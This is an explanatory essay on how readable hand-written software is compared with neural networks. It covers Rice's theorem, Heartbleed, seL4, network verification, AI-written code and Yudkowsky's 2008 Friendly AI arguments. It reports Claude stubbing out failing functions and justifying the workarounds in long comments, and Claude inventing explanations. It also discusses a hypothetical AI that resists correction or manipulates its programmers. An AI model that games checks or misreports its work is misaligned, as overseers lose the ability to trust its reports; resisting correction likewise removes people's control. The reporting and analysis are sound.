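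One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the input "xacx", it should return 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled transformer passes 14 numbers from layer to layer. Twelve encode the input. The thirteenth, calculated by a layer of neurons, records whether the current letter is an x. The fourteenth is the fraction, which an attention step calculates by averaging the thirteenth over the letters so far. Anyone who has the program can say what every number means, because the compiler gives each variable its own place.

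Weights compiled from a program are fairly readable even without that program. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a decompiler model on many pairs of programs and their compiled weights. Given new weights, it recovered the exact program in over 30% of cases, and a program that did the same thing in over 70%. Ordinary language models have no source programs to train such a decompiler on.

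Lindner and colleagues then kept the compiled weights fixed and trained an extra step to compress the numbers passed between layers into a smaller space. The letter-counting transformer worked almost as well with 6 numbers as with 14. They found that a version with 8 mostly kept the quantities that mattered separate, discarded the irrelevant letters and stored some other variables in overlapping directions, which introduced superposition into a network that had none before.

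When researchers compressed a transformer that had been compiled to sort numbers, it changed more than they had intended. The compiled version recorded where each number should go by using a separate slot for each possible position. The compressed version still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to record the position as a single quantity. Although the training explicitly penalised departures from the original intermediate results, the researchers no longer had an exact description of a model they had built themselves.

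Training doesn't always make weights hard to read. Friedman and colleagues trained transformers under constraints so strict that software could convert the trained models into readable code, as *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) recounts. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes this conversion as the reverse of what Tracr does. The constraints rule out most of the arrangements of weights that ordinary training could find.

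Learned models that are not neural networks can be easier still. A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as "Is the debt above 10,000?", and each answer leads to another question or to a decision. A program can learn the questions from data, and if there are only a few, anyone can follow them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives an even simpler example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). A program called CORELS learned these rules from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether someone would be arrested within two years:

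```
if aged 18 to 20 and male:                        arrest
otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with 2 or 3 priors:   arrest
otherwise, if more than 3 priors:                 arrest
otherwise:                                        no arrest
```

("Priors" are previous offences.) The rules look like something a person made up, and one may well object to them, but a reader can see exactly what there is to object to. They are short because CORELS, unlike ordinary network training, has a reason to keep them short. It looks for the rules that minimise

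share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

A model that combines the votes of many simple models can be hard to interpret, even when each simple model is easy to read. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how hard it is for a computer to answer standard questions about a decision, such as the smallest change to an applicant's details that would reverse it. A computer can answer this quickly for one decision tree. For a large collection of trees, even tiny ones, the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time doesn't explode in the worst cases. The problem stays manageable for a small number of trees, but it is already hard for two linear models, each a weighted sum like the bank's neuron. *Model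 Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) finds a similar gap in difficulty between single neurons and networks with several layers.

These proofs depend only on a model's structure, so the same questions would be just as hard if a programmer had written a thousand voting trees by hand. The proofs also concern worst cases for a computer, and a person may find a model confusing long before or long after it becomes that hard for a computer to analyze.

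| System | Who or what set the rules? | Neural network? | Size | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan rule | Programmer | No | Small | Yes |
| Compiled transformer | Programmer | Yes | Small | Yes, with the program |
| CORELS rules | Learning | No | Small | Yes |
| Large collection of trees | Learning | No | Large | Each tree, but not the vote |
| Nanda's addition network | Learning | Yes | Small | Largely, after much work |
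| Large language model | Learning | Yes | Very large | Only fragments |

A small system can be readable even if it is learned, like the CORELS rules, or is a network, like the compiled transformer. Reading the weights becomes hard when a flexible network is trained in the ordinary way. Training supplies no names or plan, and it can store features in overlapping directions and spread one job over many neurons. The squeezed transformers are the best evidence for this, because the researchers knew the program and held almost everything else fixed. An explanation that takes months for a small network becomes one that nobody can finish for a large network. The narrow rules are harder to attribute to a cause, since some of them may reflect the untidiness of the world that the model has to describe.

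The table has no very large network with hand-written rules because none exists. Lindner and colleagues think nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model with Tracr. Without such a network, nobody can directly check how readable it would be, or how much of the opacity of today's largest models comes from training rather than size alone.

### Could developers use readable models instead?

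Rudin argues that people could, and should, use readable models for many important decisions. She says that on tabular data, where each column already means something, such as age or income, simple models often do about as well as neural networks or large collections of trees, although many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. The CORELS rules were about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts that draws on more than 130 factors. However, COMPAS was designed by experts, not learned from data, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. The comparison therefore shows that a complicated score can be unnecessary, but it is weak evidence about neural networks.

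When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, accuracy varied by at most 1% between methods on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than switching methods did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black-box model and explain it. One team instead submitted a readable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

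Rudin also argues more generally that if many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read. The abundance that troubled Méloux and colleagues is useful here, because developers can choose among the models before using one. Finding a readable model can take a lot of computing and expert time, so Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a stricter version, in which anyone who wants to use a black box has to prove that no such alternative exists.

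Rudin's case is strong for loans and bail, but it depends on data whose columns people have already named. A photograph has only pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would be useless. She acknowledges that neural networks have a large advantage with images, and describes a compromise in which a network compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from its training data. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. The comparison does determine the answer, but the layers that compute how similar two throats are remain an ordinary network.

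Language is even further from Rudin's examples, none of which involves writing open-ended text. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, and a model has to learn which properties of a sentence matter. These properties are the model's features, and nobody has labelled them in advance, whereas people labelled the features of tabular data when they named the columns.

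## Is hand-written software really that easy to understand?

The loan rule is easy to understand partly because it is three lines long. Real programs run to thousands or millions of lines, and in some of them a serious fault or a deliberate fraud has gone unnoticed for years. Mathematicians have also proved that no general method can work out what an arbitrary program does. The difference between hand-written software and neural networks is therefore smaller than the loan rule suggests, though still considerable.

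### What Rice's theorem rules out

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly answer a question about behaviour for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Rice's theorem applies to questions such as whether a program ever approves a loan. A simple search can still answer questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "income".

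The proof is short. Suppose someone claims to have written a checker called never_approves, which takes any program and always reports correctly whether that program refuses every applicant. A programmer can then write this:

```
def contrary(income, debt):
    if never_approves(contrary):   # ask the checker about this very program
        return True                # approve everyone
    else:
        return False               # refuse everyone
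```

If the checker answers "yes, it refuses everyone", the program approves everyone. If the checker answers "no", the program refuses everyone. The checker is wrong either way, and if it runs for ever it has not answered at all, so no such checker can exist. The same trick works for any other behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The programmer puts a program with the behaviour on one branch and a program without it on the other. (The sketch takes for granted that a program can get hold of its own text, which is always possible.)

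The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it allows one that is right about many programs and sometimes answers "don't know". Engineers also choose which programs to write, so they can stick to ones they understand. Nobody at the bank needs to analyse the program above, because nobody has to use it. This freedom to choose matters for how writers on AI safety used the theorem in 2008.

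Some programming languages enforce such a choice. The Rust compiler normally rejects a program unless it can establish that the program never uses a piece of memory after giving it up. It also rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite in a form the compiler can check.

Rice's theorem does not explain why neural networks are opaque either. The theorem depends on programs being able to run forever, whereas one pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps. A computer could in principle answer any question about a network's outputs by trying every input, but in practice there are far too many inputs to try.

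### Faults in plain sight

OpenSSL is a free program library that encrypts the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. At the end of 2011, its developers accepted a new feature that lets two computers check that their connection is still alive. One sends a short message and states how long it is, and the other sends the same message back. In simplified form, the code for the reply was:

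```
reply = copy(message, stated_length)
```

If someone sent a single letter but stated its length as 60,000, the server sent back the letter and whatever came after it in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Anyone could read the code, and a second programmer had reviewed it before its release in March 2012, but the public did not learn of the fault, now known as Heartbleed, until April 2014. Each line was easy enough to read, but to find the fault a reader had to notice that no line checked the stated length against the actual length.

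From the 2009 models onwards, Volkswagen sold some diesel cars with software designed to cheat official emissions tests. The software detected a test by signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car was apparently moving, then switched on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted this in September 2015, after researchers had driven its cars on ordinary roads and measured their emissions. About 11 million cars contained the software.

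The regulators had not read the source code, so the Volkswagen case shows the harm secrecy can do more than any difficulty in reading programs. But even if they had read it, the names in the code might have misled them. Researchers who later analyzed the engine software found that its documentation described the test mode as an acoustic function.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, that even a careful reader with all the source code can be deceived. He described a compiler altered to add a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The password program's source code stays clean, but a reader could still find the alteration in the compiler's source code. Thompson's second alteration makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, so they persist even after they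 are removed from its source code.

Thompson therefore added a second alteration to the compiler. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both alterations into the result. After compiling this version once, he could delete both from the source code. The source code of both programs then showed no sign of tampering, but every compiler that people built with the tampered one still contained both alterations. Engineers have since found a way to detect this, which involves building the compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results. Without such a check, anyone who relies on a program's source code to understand it has to trust that the compiler translated it faithfully.

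### What the reading costs and what it buys

Programmers spend much of their time working out what existing software does, even when nobody has tried to hide how it works. Earlier studies estimated that this took up to half of their time, but most were done in controlled settings or followed only a few people, and they tracked only the application in which developers write code. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded what professional developers did across all their applications, including web browsers and document editors. On average, the developers spent about 58% of their time trying to understand software. This figure doesn't show how often they succeeded, and the researchers had to infer from on-screen activity when they were trying.

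The effort pays off because a programmer who has found a fault can usually repair it where it is. The repair for Heartbleed amounted to a check before the copying:

```
if stated_length > actual_length:
    return        # ignore the message
```

Website owners had to install the new version of OpenSSL and replace keys that might have leaked, but the fix left unrelated code unchanged, so nobody had to check whether changes there had broken the encryption. Developers who want to correct a language model usually train it further, which can change weights all over the network. This can affect more than they intended, as with the models that made more errors after being trained to sound warmer.

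### Proving a program correct

Code also allows something stronger than careful reading. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the machine. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives these figures:

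| | |
|---|---|
| Code in the kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly |
| Code covered by the proof | 7,500 lines of C |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages |
| Total effort | About 25 person-years |

The proof shows that the C code does only what the specification allows. A fault like Heartbleed, in which a program reads past the end of a message, could not exist in the verified part. Roughly half of the effort went into exploratory work and reusable tools. The other twelve or so person-years went into verifying the kernel itself, at a rate of about 600 lines of code per person per year. At that rate, verifying a program of half a million lines would take about 800 person-years, which helps explain why hardly any large program has such a proof.

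The proof was too long for any member of the team to keep in their head, so the team relied on a program called Isabelle to check every step. People can therefore have confidence in seL4 without understanding the whole proof, but they have to understand the specification and the assumptions, and trust the much smaller program that checks the proof.

The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct, which left room for an attack like Thompson's. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof that the binary correctly carries out the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. It also describes a proof that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what. The seL4 project acknowledges that faults may remain in the handwritten assembly,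 the boot code and some low-level memory handling, which people have reviewed by hand.

Proofs seem to catch more than the faults that mathematicians care about. The seL4 project cites a study that tested C compilers on automatically generated programs. The researchers found wrongly translated code in every compiler they tried except the development version of CompCert, whose developers had proved it correct. They tested CompCert for six years of processor time without finding any.

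### Proving things about a neural network

Researchers can prove things about networks too. Suppose the bank wants to be certain that its trained neuron refuses everyone with an income of at most 4 and a debt of at least 2. The highest total that any such applicant can reach is

0.2 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.2

which is negative, so the neuron refuses all of them. This one calculation covers infinitely many applicants and does not require anyone to know what the neuron is for.

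For a network with several layers, a verification program can calculate the range of values each neuron may take and use these ranges to calculate those of the next layer. The ranges soon become too wide, because this method doesn't account for how neurons vary together. If two neurons output the same number x, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. The program can narrow this to between −0.5 and 0.5 by treating x below 0.5 and x above 0.5 as separate cases. Further splits narrow the range more, but each round can double the number of cases.

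Better programs keep track of some of these relationships, but no known method escapes the explosion entirely. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying networks with ReLU neurons is NP-complete, like the questions about voting trees. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In such a puzzle, each of a, b and c is 0 or 1, and all of a list of clauses have to be true. For the clause "a or b or not c", a neuron can calculate

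ReLU(c − a − b)

The neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false, which happens only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. A network with one such neuron for each clause can count the false clauses, with extra neurons to restrict the inputs to 0 or 1. Proving that the total never reaches 0 is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. Here too, the difficulty doesn't come from training, and a few lines of ordinary code that checked the same clauses would pose the same problem.

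Worst cases may be rare in practice, and the tools have become much better. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claim that no counterexample exists. They hope eventually to require machine-checkable proofs. Verification programs contain faults like any other software, and the one in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

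The largest network in the competition, a photograph classifier with 138 million weights, appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel. The transformer problems used two deliberately small image classifiers with about 70,000 weights each. The task was to prove that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range would not change the answer. General-purpose language models are many thousands of times larger than these two classifiers, and developers want to know much more about them than whether a tiny change to the input would change the answer.

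Among the competition's problems, those called safeNLP are the closest to a question about honesty. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks. To help with this, a small network of about 4,000 weights has to recognise when a user is asking. Another model first turns a question such as "Are you a robot?", along with many rewordings of it, into lists of 30 numbers. The benchmark defines a box around these points, and the verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer for every point inside. The proof doesn't cover rewordings that land outside the box, or what the chatbot then tells the user.

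For a whole language model, the more basic problem is that nobody can write the specification. The rules for seL4 concern memory and permissions, which exist inside the machine and have exact definitions. An honest model, however, is one that doesn't assert what it takes to be false. To specify this mathematically, someone would have to define which patterns of activations count as the model taking something to be false, and which strings of words count as asserting it. Proposals for provably safe AI have to deal with this gap, but it isn't unique to neural networks. A hand-written chatbot would need the same missing definitions.

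### Code that few people have read

The comparison so far has assumed that people write the source code, but by 2026 this was often untrue. For example, the program Vibecheck came second in the verification competition, settling 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

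*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger case. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and its 535,496 lines of code were written in a language called Zig. Many of its bugs came from using memory after releasing it, or from never releasing it. Sumner wanted to move to Rust because its compiler catches many such mistakes. He estimated that a small team would need a year. Instead, copies of an unreleased Claude model did the rewrite in 11 days, writing up to 1,300 lines a minute and adding over a million lines. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in reporting success, though he also describes several things that went wrong.

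At 300 lines an hour, one person would need nearly two years of full-time work to read a million lines. Sumner read some of the output and adjusted the instructions when he saw problems. Otherwise, he relied on tests containing a million checks and on other copies of Claude. Two of these copies reviewed every change, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a piece of memory to another library to close, but freed the memory before the library had finished with it. The code looked plausible and the Rust compiler had accepted it, but a reviewing copy found the fault.

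Sumner's account also gives a reason to read comments in such code with care. At one stage, when functions would not compile, Claude replaced them with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later the problem was gone.

The rewrite kept the old program's structure, so developers who knew the Zig version could still find their way around the Rust one. The rewrite also went into use quickly. Willison (2026) searched the readable text in Claude Code's binary and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. He concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

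Bun is one unusual project, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in the daily work of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

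| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. Reviewers can read a change closely and approve it without writing anything, and the engineer who asked for the change may have read it too, but He et al. could not observe either. The drop in human review also wasn't confined to AI-written code, since changes by the same engineer in the same month were about equally likely to get a human review whether or not AI had written them.

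The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but say that this measure would miss many defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain. Heartbleed, for example, would not have shown up in it for over two years.

Until someone reads it, a program is about as poorly understood as a neural network. But people can read it, starting with the part that matters most, such as the code that handles payments. Its functions have names, and a compiler or tests can check some of its properties before anyone looks at it. People can usually fix a fault by changing the lines responsible and leaving the rest alone. All this is true whether a person or a model wrote the code, so a model that is hard to understand can produce a program that is much easier to understand than the model itself.

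AI-written code may have no author who can explain why a line is there. Claude will give reasons if asked, but it may invent them, as it did when it explained how it added 36 and 59. Here, though, a programmer can at least check them against the code.

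## What did writers on AI safety expect around 2008?

Around 2008, only a few people wrote about how to keep a very powerful AI beneficial. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the most detailed treatment in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research organisation in California. His goal was Friendly AI, a powerful AI designed to remain beneficial to people. He had already used the term in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He wanted a design that people understood, and he expected the AI to learn and to rewrite itself. Readers sometimes mistakenly think he wanted programmers to write it line by line, like the loan rule.

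### Choosing a design that people can understand

In his draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) starts from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Engineers can still build chips that multiply correctly, because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, an engineer can promise that a bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles without being able to analyse every possible steel structure. She picks one she can analyse and adds a safety margin, so she doesn't need to know the exact load that would break it.

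Yudkowsky thought that some early AI researchers expected neural networks trained by backpropagation to be intelligent but could not explain why. He compared them to alchemists, who expected a recipe to turn lead into gold but could not explain why it shouldn't turn gold into lead. He feared that later researchers would get an intelligent system by piling up algorithms that happened to work, and would be equally vague about why it should be friendly. He thought their ignorance need not be fatal if they were aware of it, but the danger was that they would believe the system was friendly and switch it on.

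Yudkowsky wanted builders to know, before they built a powerful AI, what outcome it would steer towards, which he calls its target. They wouldn't have to predict everything it would do. A visitor whose friend drives her to the airport through a strange city can predict where they will end up without being able to predict the turns. Similarly, the programmers of a chess program that plays better than they do can be fairly sure that it will beat them, even though they can't predict each of its moves. If they could, they would play as well as it does.

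### A goal that survives rewriting

Yudkowsky expected such an AI to improve its own program, and people often told him that it could then delete any constraint its makers had given it. He replied that being able to do something is not a motive for doing it. He said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he prefers that people stay alive, and he argued that an AI that valued human life would have the same reason to keep that value.

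But it might change the value by mistake. Suppose each rewrite has a 99% chance of leaving the goal intact. (The figure is invented.) After 100 rewrites, the chance that the goal is still intact is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

and after 1,000 it is about 0.00004. Even with a 99.9% chance for each rewrite, the result after 1,000 is only 0.37 again. A system that rewrites itself many times therefore needs a method that almost never fails.

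Yudkowsky's best candidate was formal proof, which engineers used for chips with 155 million transistors because they could not repair them after sale. A person chooses the intermediate results, and software fills in the steps between them and checks the whole proof, as with seL4. A proof of ten billion steps is then as reliable as a proof of ten. He suggested that an AI might also do the person's part, inventing changes to itself and proving that they preserved its goal. He offered this as one possibility without developing it, and he did not have a mathematical statement of the goal, which any such proof would need.

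According to Yudkowsky, two of the most powerful techniques of the time were unsuited to building Friendly AI. In evolutionary programming, a computer makes random changes to many candidate programs, tests the results and keeps the best. The winning program usually does what its developers asked in the circumstances they tested, but it may also do something else that no test revealed. Neural networks were opaque, and he saw no easy way to change that. The people who had spent decades improving both techniques had focused on performance and had not considered Friendly AI.

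This could lead to what he called the nightmare scenario, in which researchers would have mature, powerful techniques that could be combined into an unfriendly AI, but could not build a Friendly one without redoing about thirty years of work. He compared it to the Y2K problem, in which programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits and companies later paid heavily to fix the programs. Developers could not expect to add friendliness as a separate module after finishing everything else.

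He thought faster computers would make matters worse. The more computing power researchers have, the less they need to understand to build something intelligent. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced the human brain without any understanding. More computing power does not obviously help anyone give an AI the right goal, so faster computers make it easier to succeed at AI while failing at Friendly AI.

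Yudkowsky also thought that an AI might become far more intelligent very suddenly, and he explained this by comparison with the first nuclear reactor. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average. The chain will die out after a total of about

1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

improvements. If the average is 1.0006 instead, the chain can grow without limit. A small change in the system could therefore have an enormous effect, and programmers might lose the ability to correct it before they had noticed that anything was wrong. He considered sudden jumps likely but admitted that he could not calculate how likely. He also had a practical reason for assuming them, which was that a plan designed for a sudden jump should still be useful if progress turned out to be slow, whereas a plan designed for slow progress might fail completely in a jump.

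Much of his demand for exactness depends on this assumption. If the first powerful AI determines what happens to all the others, developers can't accept a method that sometimes goes wrong, as they could if they had many years to find and fix mistakes.

### The tanks and the weather

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger of learned systems with a story. The US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained a network on half of each set. The network classified the other 100 photographs correctly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

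The researchers in the story had tested the network on held-back examples, as developers are supposed to do. Someone guessing at random would have only one chance in 2<sup>100</sup> of getting all 100 photographs right, so the network had clearly learned something. The test could not show what, because the held-back photographs had the same flaw as the ones used in training. If a programmer had written the same rule by hand, it might have looked like this:

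```
def contains_tank(photo):
    return average_brightness(photo) < 0.5
```

Anyone who read the second line would have asked what brightness had to do with tanks.

The story may well be untrue. Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that he could not find a first-hand report of it. Fraser (1998), which he cited, also says it might be apocryphal. Fraser adds that an automatically trained network with more than a few dozen neurons is almost impossible to analyse. Versions of the story also differ on what the network had actually learned.

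*Machine learning and unintended consequences* later quoted an email from the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who said the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in a picture. At the end, he stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day. Fredkin's account reverses the weather in Yudkowsky's version and mentions no failed test by the army. If he remembered correctly, the story began as an audience member's suggestion about what might have gone wrong.

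The story is therefore no evidence of how often networks fail in this way, although it illustrates the problem correctly.

### Hibbard's happy faces

Yudkowsky told the story in an argument with Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed giving intelligent machines a basic emotion of love for all people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language. Their designers would then build this ability into more intelligent machines, which would treat human happiness as a reward, learn to predict how happy people would be in future, and act on those predictions.

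This proposal puts a learned component in the place where an error matters most, because the component defines what the machine is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling and frowning people would also count a tiny picture of a smiling face:

| What the machine brings about | Are people happy? | Does it look like a smile? |
|---|---|---|
| It helps someone, who smiles | Yes | Yes |
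| It upsets someone, who frowns | No | No |
| It makes tiny pictures of smiling faces | No | Yes |

If training includes only cases like those in the top two rows, a network that has learned "people are happy" gets the same score as one that has learned "this looks like a smile". The difference appears only when a machine can produce smiles without making anyone happy. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent machine covering the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. By then, its programmers would probably be unable to change it if it resisted.

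Yudkowsky argued that such an intelligent machine could understand perfectly what its programmers had meant and still have no reason to do it. In his view, the code determined the machine's goals, rather than giving it instructions that it could reject if they seemed mistaken.

After reading a draft of the chapter, Hibbard objected that the comparison with the tanks did not apply to reinforcement learning in general. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring rewards. He also pointed out that he had replaced his 2001 proposal in 2004. In the newer version, people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would train its actions. People could therefore keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness, whereas the researchers in the story trained their network once and handed it over.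 Hibbard added that a superintelligent machine would be better than people at recognising expressions, so a tiny picture would not fool it.

Continued correction is an improvement for as long as people can give it. But the point about being fooled misses Yudkowsky's objection. The machine he described can tell a picture from a person, but both count toward its goal. The newer proposal has a similar weakness, because a powerful machine might find ways to make people express agreement. Yudkowsky raised this possibility when he suggested that a machine designed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewrite their brains until they were satisfied. He did not show, however, that a network trained in Hibbard's way would prefer pictures to people, only that the training examples would not rule it out.

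If developers could read the network, they could check whether it responded to happiness or to the shape of a mouth, but not whether happiness was the right goal. Readable code helps mainly with what Yudkowsky calls technical failure, in which builders misunderstand how their own code works. It helps less with philosophical failure, in which they build what they intended and it turns out to be the wrong thing.

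### Neither logic nor neural networks

In 2008 many people thought of AI as a contest between logic and neural networks. Logic-based programs worked with statements that people typed in. For example, a program given "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" would conclude that Socrates is mortal. In a blog post that November, Yudkowsky took neither side. He thought these logic-based programs would never become generally intelligent, even on a computer the size of the moon.

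He even thought that neural networks were easier to analyse in one way, because more of their work happens on the chip, where it can be inspected. A programmer who types "human" in source code knows what the word means, but the program would work in exactly the same way if she had typed "X17". Most of the thinking has happened in her head, where nobody can inspect it. Names in source code can therefore make a program seem to contain more knowledge than it does.

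He also did not think that networks were always mysterious. He had seen a video of a robot that learned to run in about a minute, controlled by a network of roughly twenty neurons. Its builders knew how the network worked because they had based it on a detailed study of biology and given every neuron its own name and equation.

*Selling Nonapples* (2008), another of his November posts, praises a method that combines written code with learning. Its example is CES, a programming language designed by Sebastian Thrun, whose team later won a 2005 desert race for driverless cars. CES let programmers handle uncertain information directly and leave gaps in their code for training to fill. Thrun used it to write a 137-line program for a robot that delivered mail along corridors. The program needed less than two hours of training, and he said that comparable systems usually took at least a hundred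 times as much code. In another case, a 52-line program replaced one of 5,000 lines.

The bank could do something similar with its loan rule:

```
def approve_loan(income, debt):
    limit = LEARNED_NUMBER * income   # training supplies the number
    return debt < limit
```

(This is a sketch of the idea, not real CES code.) Training sets the number, as it did for the bank's neuron, but a programmer has decided what it is used for. If training produced 0.9, an employee would see at once that the bank was accepting debts of up to 90% of income.

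Yudkowsky contrasted Thrun's approach with that of Rodney Brooks, who built robots from many simple reflexes without a central plan. He said engineers seldom used Brooks's method in commercial systems because it was nearly impossible to program. A reader replied that the best robot football teams had used it because it was simple, and Yudkowsky said he was now less sure. Another reader pointed out that Thrun's team had relied heavily on supervised learning (training on labelled examples), which Yudkowsky had criticised in Hibbard's proposal. This reader argued that any AI would need parts too simple to be friendly themselves.

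The two positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish learning facts from learning goals. A car that mistakes a shadow for a rock still has the goal of finishing the race, whereas a mistake in Hibbard's network would change the machine's goal. Yudkowsky's strongest objections in his chapter are to learned goals. He was happy for an AI to learn facts, and remarked that programmers who believed the Sun orbited the Earth could still build an AI that discovered the truth, provided they understood how to reason from evidence.

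Yudkowsky was much harsher about people who welcomed opacity. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (December 2008) describes his conversation with a man who asked whether he used neural networks. Yudkowsky emphatically said no, which disappointed the man, who thought it wonderful that networks solved problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky answered that people's ignorance of a network is a fact about the people, so it can't be what makes the network work.

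The same post lists ways in which people hoped to create AI without understanding intelligence:

- running the best available neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain
- waiting for the internet to become complex enough
- entering a vast number of common-sense facts
- copying a human brain piece by piece
- simulating evolution

Yudkowsky conceded that copying a brain or simulating evolution would eventually create intelligence, given enough time and computing power. But he argued that people who created it without understanding it would have no grounds for expecting the result to be good. He called for people to build AI as "the exact application of an exact art" in the chapter's closing lines.

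He was less clear about how much of a learned system people had to understand. In the comments under the December post, he praised modern statistical learning because researchers could often say what kind of regularity an algorithm exploited. He also didn't find it mysterious that a team that spoke no Arabic had built Google's Arabic translator. The team understood the learning method, and he thought their ignorance of Arabic mattered no more than the poor chess of Deep Blue's programmers, whose computer beat the world champion in 1997. But the researchers in the tank story could have understood their learning method just as well. Knowing how a system learns may be enough when people can check each translation, but when a system learned a goal, he also wanted to know what it had learned.

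### Hanson on insight and detail

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that a compact theory of intelligence existed. He thought that a capable mind consisted mostly of many particular facts and skills accumulated over time, and that its overall design mattered less than AI researchers supposed. He and Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI on a shared blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges.

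He therefore had some sympathy for Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat believed that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that they would learn faster once people had given them enough knowledge to start from. Yudkowsky saw this as one of several ways people hoped to create intelligence without understanding it. He thought that adding another million statements would not help if the program did not understand any of them.

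In a brief comment on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Hanson objected that some systems may just be a mass of details, which nobody can master without mastering the details. He added that anyone counting on great insights should ask how many they would need and how often such insights come. Yudkowsky replied that people should first ask whether a compact theory exists, and then, as a separate question, whether they can find it in time.

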